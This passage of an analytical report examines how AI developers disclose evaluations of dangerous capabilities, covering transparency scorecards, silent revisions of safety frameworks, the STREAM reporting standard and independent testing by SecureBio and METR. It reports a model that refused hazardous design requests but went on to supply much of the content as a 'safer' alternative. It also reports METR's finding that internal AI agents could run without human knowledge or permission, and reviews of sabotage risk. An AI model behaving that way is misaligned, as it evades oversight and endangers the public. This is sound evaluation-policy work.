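The main weakness is that every indicator counts the same. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, and one point for disclosing the overlap between its training and test data, which none did. Only 14 of the 100 indicators belong to the groups on capabilities, risks and the safeguards built into the model. If Calder earned every point except those 14, it would score 86 and come second to IBM.

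In 2025, Writer came second with 72 points, although it was not among the four companies that published risk results at release. OpenAI scored 35, but it earned eight points to Writer's six on the 14 indicators about capabilities, risks and safeguards. A biosecurity specialist who used total scores to decide whose disclosures to read first would wrongly put Writer ahead of OpenAI.

IBM earned every point on risk, but the results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report concern explicit content, deception, discrimination, violence, drug abuse, leaks of personal data and harmful information in general. Those results don't show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. They are also for Granite 3.0, while the Index assessed IBM on Granite 3.3. Granite is a small model and may well pose no such danger, but neither its score of 95 nor its perfect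 risk score establishes that.

So a company can score well while revealing little about dangerous capabilities. The Index's designers wanted to measure openness about everything from water use to working conditions, so this isn't a failure by their standards. Only readers who treat the total score as a measure of something narrower will be misled, and they can use the scores for each topic instead, which the team also publishes.

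A single point can't show how good an answer is either. Calder could earn the point for publishing a risk evaluation with its rigorous test or its weak one. STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, covers individual tests in more detail. In 2025 the Transparency Index also began to award points to companies that admit they lack a piece of information and say who has it. That rewards honesty, but two companies with the same score may have revealed very different amounts of information.

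Companies can also learn to write for the scorers. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers the team supplied. This makes them easy to read and compare, which is one purpose of a standard, but a high score may then reflect careful form-filling as much as a habit of openness.

### Letting experts decide what matters

Expert judgement is one alternative to equal weights. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, weighting the indicators within each area as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to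 get an overall grade.

In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. Risk assessment, one of the six areas, covers dangerous-capability tests, how openly a company describes its elicitation, trials with human users and outside review. OpenAI came first in that area, although it had scored below average in the Transparency Index. The results differ because the two indexes measure different things, and the risk assessment grade is much closer to what a reader of capability disclosures needs.

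This flexibility makes the grades harder to interpret. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer thought a company was mediocre or that some thought it was good and others terrible. A different panel might also grade the same evidence differently. The overall grade still weights the six areas equally, so risk assessment counts only as much as the area that includes watermarking and user privacy.

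Some indicators have little to do with disclosure. One indicator under information sharing is whether a company endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. An endorsement may indicate a company's attitude to risk, but not what its models can do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey.

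Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, tracked how well 13 model providers document the effects of their models after release. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes the four practices the group examined: sharing usage data, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. The group divided these into 19 smaller processes and reviewed more than 150 documents. A few leading organisations are working out what to share, while most others are slow to follow. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs, but not how often it causes harm or serious incidents.

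People could eventually use that kind of record to test a developer's predictions. If Calder reports before release that Larch is no use to hackers, later incidents would show whether it was right, if somebody publishes them. However, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary promises focus increasingly on private disclosure. Outside scorers will miss confidential reports, so a company that moves information from a public report to a private one may look more secretive than it is.

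Scorers also need to decide how to treat companies that publish nothing. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded the five training data summaries they could find in March 2026. Four passed, one with straight A's. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary, although European law requires one. The 80% pass rate covers only published summaries, so it would be a very misleading description of the industry.

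### Measuring silent revisions

All these scorecards grade developers as of a particular date, and companies later revise their documents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked how much a reader would learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that commit a company to a practice, whether firmly or loosely.

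A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what a test result leads to. Rewording alone doesn't count. Zhu then placed each material change in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the account tells readers that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's change log stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from not releasing it to deploying it with safeguards.
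- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it changed. Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting how often it updates its framework, but not that it would now discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six.
- **Silent:** the account does not mention the change. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Only an optional clause on outside testing survived, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this.

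The silent revision rate has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

> strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The rates differ so much because developers often describe a whole group of changes in one vague line.

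| Revision | Form of account | Words in account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
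| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts did not reliably announce a larger share of the changes. Google DeepMind announced about half of its changes in version 3.1 in 358 words, while Anthropic announced a third of its changes in version 3.0 in 14,274 words. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, but eight revisions are too few to measure this well or to tell whether lists do better than prose.

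The other four revisions came from xAI, which published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Zhu's choice makes sense for studying how good the published accounts are, but the higher figures are closer to what a reader following the whole industry would experience.

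### A revision with five changes

Anthropic sometimes publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows readers every edit, so Zhu gives revisions that come with one a rate of zero. To check this, Zhu traced a thirteenth pair, versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's safety framework. Of the 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes, so both rates are 0 out of 5.

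Anthropic also published a short version history and a change log. Suppose a reader had only those two. They announce three of the five changes. The change log mentions a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but doesn't say how the practice changed. Neither document mentions the fifth, which concerns when a model used inside the company needs a risk report. Without the redline, the rates are:

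> strict rate = (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%
>
> lenient rate = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

Redlines show every edit but don't identify which ones matter. In this one, nine of the 15 edits produced the five material changes, and the other six were minor, such as a new date or version number. A reader can sort through 15 edits, but a complete rewrite could contain hundreds. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require developers to explain their revisions, but a true explanation can still omit most of the changes.

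### Whether developers hide the changes that look bad

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, which would lower it to about 48%. The frameworks were therefore gaining commitments while many of the old ones became looser. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker. Excluding these cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

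A weaker policy also isn't necessarily less safe, since a company might drop a test because a better one has replaced it. But some losses make measurement much harder. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The company's announcement of the new version described its definitions as sharper, but this threshold now refers only to "historical rates", which makes it much harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed it.

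Developers mentioned weakenings and strengthenings of their commitments about equally often, but were less likely to say plainly that a commitment had become weaker. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. The gap on the strict standard is consistent with the theory of voluntary disclosure, which predicts that developers prefer to publicise good news, but the gap almost disappears on the lenient standard.

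The comparison is also based on only 54 strengthenings, and OpenAI's revision had two. Zhu does not claim that anyone deliberately hid changes. The people who write a change log may simply be proudest of what they added.

### How far to trust the rates

The biggest weakness in Zhu's study is that no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first pass, and Zhu, who had also written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, reviewed the disputed cases. Later checks also used Claude models. Two of them agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

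The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because many changes first classified as silent were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, since it counts both categories the same way. The finding that developers leave most material changes at least partly unexplained is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many they never mention.

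Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its two revisions account for 42% of the changes used to calculate the headline rates. This may not have affected the results, but it is a good reason for people outside the company to code a sample themselves. Zhu has published the material they would need.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company rewrites one commitment as three, a single unexplained change can become three silent ones. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced in the account, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured revisions to other regulated documents in the same way, so it's unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at explaining their revisions.

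Like the Transparency Index, the silent revision rate gives every item equal weight. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and explained the decision at length. This was probably the most important loss in the revision, but it improves the company's rate because it counts as an announced change. Anthropic also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It didn't mention this, so it counts as one silent change. A company can therefore weaken its framework and still have a low rate, as long as it explains the changes.

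Version numbers don't solve the problem, because companies don't always update them. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept its web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. Anyone who scores a framework should therefore save a copy of the file and give its date, so others can tell which promises the score refers to.

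## Grading how test results are reported

A company can earn the Transparency Index's point for publishing a risk evaluation whether it explains the test in one paragraph or ten pages. In August 2025, researchers from METR, Stanford, SecureBio and GovAI published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for grading how benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological abilities are explained. SecureBio builds tests of AI models' knowledge of biology, and GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.

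### What STREAM requires

The three lead authors each wrote a draft, based on a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI published in 2024 and on faults they had noticed in recent model reports. They merged the drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version, and the team clarified the wording in response. One aim was to make empty answers hard to write. A developer can answer "How did you develop the test?" with almost anything, so STREAM has narrower questions, such as whether somebody independent reviewed the answer key.

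| Group | Criteria | What the model report must state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer | A score has no bearing on danger until somebody connects the test to a realistic threat |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how people or AI models graded open answers | A faulty answer key or a lenient grader can change the score of the same model |
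| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits | Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Readers can separate a real difference from chance and see whether the developer picked favourable conditions |
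| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored, and what time and tools they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | A score of 60% means little until readers know what a specialist would get |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements | Readers can judge whether the conclusion follows from the results |

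No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Six cover the grading of open answers, so they don't apply to a multiple-choice test. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the developer has a human comparison, so a multiple-choice test has to meet 19 or 20 criteria in total.

The standard comes with sample text about invented models. In one sample, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, because science undergraduates score 60% on the test and its questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and leads to more testing. Without this explanation, readers could easily give high and low scores the same weight as evidence.

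Another sample shows how elicitation affects scores. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with extra software, a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts. The sample score given elsewhere for experts is 62%. A developer could make the model look clearly worse than the experts or about as good by publishing only one of its two results.

Two of the interpretation criteria concern what happens after the test. Developers must predict how much the model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, because users often find better ways to run a model after its release. If anyone can download the model, the forecast must also cover the next one to two years. Developers must also state how long their safety team had to consider the results, since some companies have allowed only hours or days.

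Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is to state how many people took part and their qualifications, and the fuller requirement adds how the developer recruited them. A report scores 1 on a criterion if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The information has to appear in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have already published it, so that readers don't have to gather the evidence from several documents. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the standard, consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

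A perfect grade would not show that a model is safe, or even that its developer tested it well. Calder could test Larch with poor tools and little computing time, describe the testing accurately, and get a perfect grade. The description would still be useful, because readers would know to give a reassuring result little weight.

The grades also cover only the tests that a developer chooses to report, and none of the 28 criteria requires the developer to list every test it ran. This is the most serious gap in the standard, because selective reporting can do so much damage. A criterion requiring a full list would help, although outsiders would still need some way to check the list.

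### Details too hazardous to publish

Some of the information STREAM calls for, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. A developer can leave out these details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the model report includes that party's statement about them, called an attestation. For elicitation, the independent party would study the full prompts and settings, decide whether the testers followed good practice, and state its conclusion publicly.

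Readers then have to trust the attester, and they learn little from a statement the attester would also have made about poor work. For example, a government institute could confirm that it received Calder's elicitation details whether the test was good or bad. Readers would learn much more if the institute stated that it had read the transcripts, found that Larch had enough time and tools, and disagreed with one of Calder's conclusions.

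The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is more cautious and sorts information into three tiers. Companies should publish the research question, the general method, an example question, the main findings, the human baseline and the study's limitations. They should share full threat scenarios, detailed interpretation and elicitation details only with trusted researchers, companies and government agencies. Specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private test sets should stay with the developer and the few others who need them.

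The Frontier Model Forum's main conflict with STREAM is over elicitation and interpretation, which outsiders need to judge a score. The forum acknowledges that many experts wanted elicitation details made public, but it did not find enough agreement to recommend this. It suggests that companies could publish rougher information, such as the hours they spent. Attestation is a reasonable compromise, because the forum already accepts that companies can show these details to trusted outsiders. The only extra step is for one of those outsiders to publish its findings.

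Some experts also told the forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. That seems right, since details of a test the model failed are less useful to an attacker, and a claim of absence is harder to check. But a company that finds a dangerous ability may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. If every company followed both practices, readers could guess the result from the length of the report.

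### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write STREAM, used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole would probably score lower. For most tests, two of them graded separately and all three then met to settle disagreements. Only one did the first grading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. They invited each company's safety team to object before they finalised the grades.

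The results cover 23 criteria. For eight of them, at least one report met the requirement in full for at least one test, and for another eight the best report met it in part. No report met the other seven, even in part. A report that combined the companies' best answers for each criterion would have scored 12 out of 23 (8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5).

The real reports were less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things. Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, but it omitted the expert scores that they included. Reed and colleagues point out that companies could fix many of these gaps by copying one another, or by looking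 up the number of questions in a benchmark's original paper.

The seven criteria that no report met include three of the most important. None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell from its description whether a model had to recall facts, make plans or give precise technical instructions. A single question with the pathogen's name removed would have helped, and OpenAI had published redacted questions of this kind in 2024.

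On March 18, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, recommended publishing an example question. OpenAI released the o3 report on April 16, and the other two followed in May and June. The voluntary guidance allows companies to withhold hazardous material, but it also suggests redaction as an alternative. It had no visible effect on these reports, even though an example question is one of the easiest items to supply.

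None of the reports fully described elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be unwise while the science is young. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would be alarming before testing begins, and remain free to change their interpretation when they learn something new.

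These grades describe three documents from a few months in 2025, all written before STREAM existed. The graders had to use judgement, and they expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their decisions.

### Two models with the same score

The virology test described earlier has an easier form, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. OpenAI used this form in the o3 report, where o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virologists' laboratory problems.

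SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the form it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer.

| Form of the test | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

The easier form may have reached its ceiling, where better models no longer score higher. A model can sometimes find the one correct answer by ruling out the least plausible options, without knowing whether each remaining statement is true. Guessing is also more likely to succeed, since a guesser has a 20% chance of picking the single correct statement out of five, but only a 1 in 31 chance of choosing the right combination when one or more could be correct.

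OpenAI did not conceal which form it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Under STREAM, a developer that departs from a designer's recommended method has to acknowledge this and briefly explain why. Readers would have learned from such a note that two equal scores might hide an improvement, but not how large the improvement was, because measuring that required running the harder test.

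The form of the test also affects comparisons with people. The experts averaged 22.1% on the harder version, so that figure shouldn't be compared with o3's 59% on the easier one. Reed and colleagues add expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, but the experts' virology score comes from the harder version and Gemini's from the easier one. They note the mismatch in the caption, but the bars alone exaggerate how well Gemini did against the experts.

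### Whether the results support the conclusion

A report can include all the right numbers and still give no reason to think they show a model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticised the same three developers for this. OpenAI had concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though they were close. But it also reported that o3 was approaching the maximum useful score on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Those results seem to suggest danger, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise.

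Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so being weaker doesn't make Sonnet 4 harmless.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models' abilities because of poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts. Extra attempts matter because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a user can often pick out the attempt that worked. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so while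 they are good evidence of how large the errors can be, they are not good evidence of how common they are.

The developers do not appear to have replied directly. One reader of the essay defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a long project. The laboratory trial described earlier gives this some support, since novices with mid-2025 models did no better at the core tasks than novices without them. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3, but it needed to make that argument in its report. Similarly, Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests were too weak to rule them out.

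The STREAM grades support the charge, because no report explained what would have falsified its conclusion. Industry guidance from the same period treats such explanations as optional. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum writes only that reports "may include" an explanation of how a company chose its thresholds and why a given score does or does not remove an obstacle to causing harm.

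### What changed by 2026

Some recent reports contain the kinds of detail STREAM calls for, including the effect of refusals on one of OpenAI's biology scores for GPT-6 Astra and the disagreement among Anthropic's experts about Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also revises its report after release. On September 22, 2026, for example, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. These practices make the reports more useful to readers, but a full grade would require checking every criterion for every test.

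The conclusions have changed as well. OpenAI's July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card treats the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This partly meets Stein-Perlman's objection, because a company that assumes an ability is present no longer has to show that it is absent.

The same problem recurs at the next threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Disclosing this doubt is useful, but readers also need to know what would have changed the decision. The complaint that Anthropic had not made clear how high Mythos 5.2's biology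 scores would have to go suggests that the problem remained unsolved in November.

Once a company accepts that its model may be dangerous, its case for releasing the model depends mainly on safeguards. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active during a test, but it does not grade how well they tested those safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best-performing models refused more than 90%. If a model could help someone make a weapon, its refusal rate may matter more than its virology score.

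### Tracking thousands of results

Three experts grading reports by hand can't keep up with the whole industry. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing databases to track about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reported scores differ from it. It has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language one for policymakers.

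The system also traces a score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH", a well-known mathematics benchmark, is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Unlike STREAM, Evaluation Cards have no pass mark. Companies may find that easier to accept, but readers must decide how much missing information is too much.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% omitted the limit on the length of the model's output. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

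These figures cover only what the databases recorded. A database may omit a setting that a developer mentions in a long PDF, so the developers' zero does not prove that they disclosed nothing. A policymaker who uses a public database to compare models still lacks that information, whether the developer or the database left it out. Most of the benchmarks also measure general performance rather than dangerous abilities.

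Independent repetition was rare, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs only one party had reported a score. Different organisations had used the same measure in 181 groups of scores, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The share was only 7.2% across all pairs reported by more than one party, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results count as comparable.

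*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes another format, which records the circumstances of an evaluation instead of the properties of the model. Companies could add this information to their existing model reports. Many formats already exist, and the harder problem is getting companies to use any of them.

### Whether reporting standards work

McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine as a precedent. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting clinical trials in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Many journals endorse it, and researchers have studied its effects for much longer than any AI standard has existed.

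Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 studies of the CONSORT reporting checklist, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They compared trials in journals that endorsed the checklist with trials in journals that didn't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

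The largest difference was in whether researchers explained how they kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Staff who know this can bias a trial by steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. Even in endorsing journals, only 45% of trials described this step adequately, compared with 22% in the others. The checklist may have doubled the rate, or better journals may have been more likely to endorse it, since few of the studies adjusted for such differences.

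Reporting checklists seem to work better when journals enforce them than when they only endorse them. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012) studied a CONSORT checklist for the abstracts of medical papers. Abstracts in journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist included an average of 5.41 of nine items, 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. Journals without an active enforcement policy did not show this improvement.

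A paper that looks complete can still leave out unwelcome results. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals that endorsed CONSORT against the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

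More complete reports may not help readers who don't understand them. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes comparing short and detailed versions of an AI evaluation report to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. That would be a better test of a reporting standard than counting the items companies filled in.

AI developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can send one back for missing information. STREAM could still help willing companies, as CONSORT probably helped willing researchers, but the medical evidence gives little reason to expect companies to comply fully with a voluntary checklist. Goldacre and colleagues could find the missing outcomes only because researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. A similar public record of planned AI tests would let outsiders notice when a developer left one out.

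## Checking disclosures by independent testing

A model report can meet every criterion in STREAM and still contain errors that readers can't detect, because they see only what the developer chose to write down. Outsiders need access to the model, the raw evidence or both to find such errors. Anyone can test a model that is already public, and METR has tested several Chinese models without their developers' involvement. For an unreleased or internally deployed model, outsiders need the developer's permission, which usually comes with conditions on what they may see and publish.

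### A week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The filter that normally blocks dangerous biology questions was off, so the testers could see more of what the model itself would do. They gave it written tests and design tasks with software tools, and three biologists with PhDs questioned it for a total of about 22 hours.

The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic also use, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and any human expert. The comparison with experts is loose because they often answer only some of the questions. On a different test, for example, the one expert who beat the model had answered two questions.

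The most useful finding was that, in one design task, the model refused at the start of every run but often went on to offer a "safer" alternative that contained much of what the tester had asked for. A developer could truthfully report a 100% refusal rate for this task, but that figure would make the model look much safer than it was, and nobody would notice without reading the transcripts.

Refusals also make it hard to compare models. In a test about dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been the easier ones, so we can't tell from the scores which model knows more.

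SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It also couldn't tell how often the finished product would refuse, because it tested with the filter off. It published the dates, versions and main settings, but did not state whether OpenAI had to approve the text.

### Who controls publication

METR was more explicit about its terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

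The warning matters even if OpenAI never came close to using that right. A reassuring conclusion is weaker evidence if the company would have blocked an alarming one, for the same reason that Calder's one favourable result out of five was weak evidence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser control in the testing for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and they answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

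None of the four companies could veto the public report, though each could redact its own information. A company could also withdraw partway through without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with developers and that this influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that the report is too polite to the companies.

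In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their reasoning.

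UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with only METR at the top. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. The phrase "independently tested" in a model report could describe either arrangement, so a disclosure should name the evaluator and state who had final approval over publication.

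### Reviewing the developer's own argument

An outsider can also review the developer's case for safety instead of building a new one. This takes less work, but the reviewer starts from evidence that the developer picked.

METR did several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. For the first, in March, it read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and how Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

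The second review, in May, found more problems. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of how people used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find it hard to judge such things about their own work. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the model's record since release supported it.

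Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its disclosure did not show that it was. An attestation should report both findings, because a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the second.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms.

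Redactions mattered far more in November's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself caused much of the increase. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. But the speed-up might not extend to messier work, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change.

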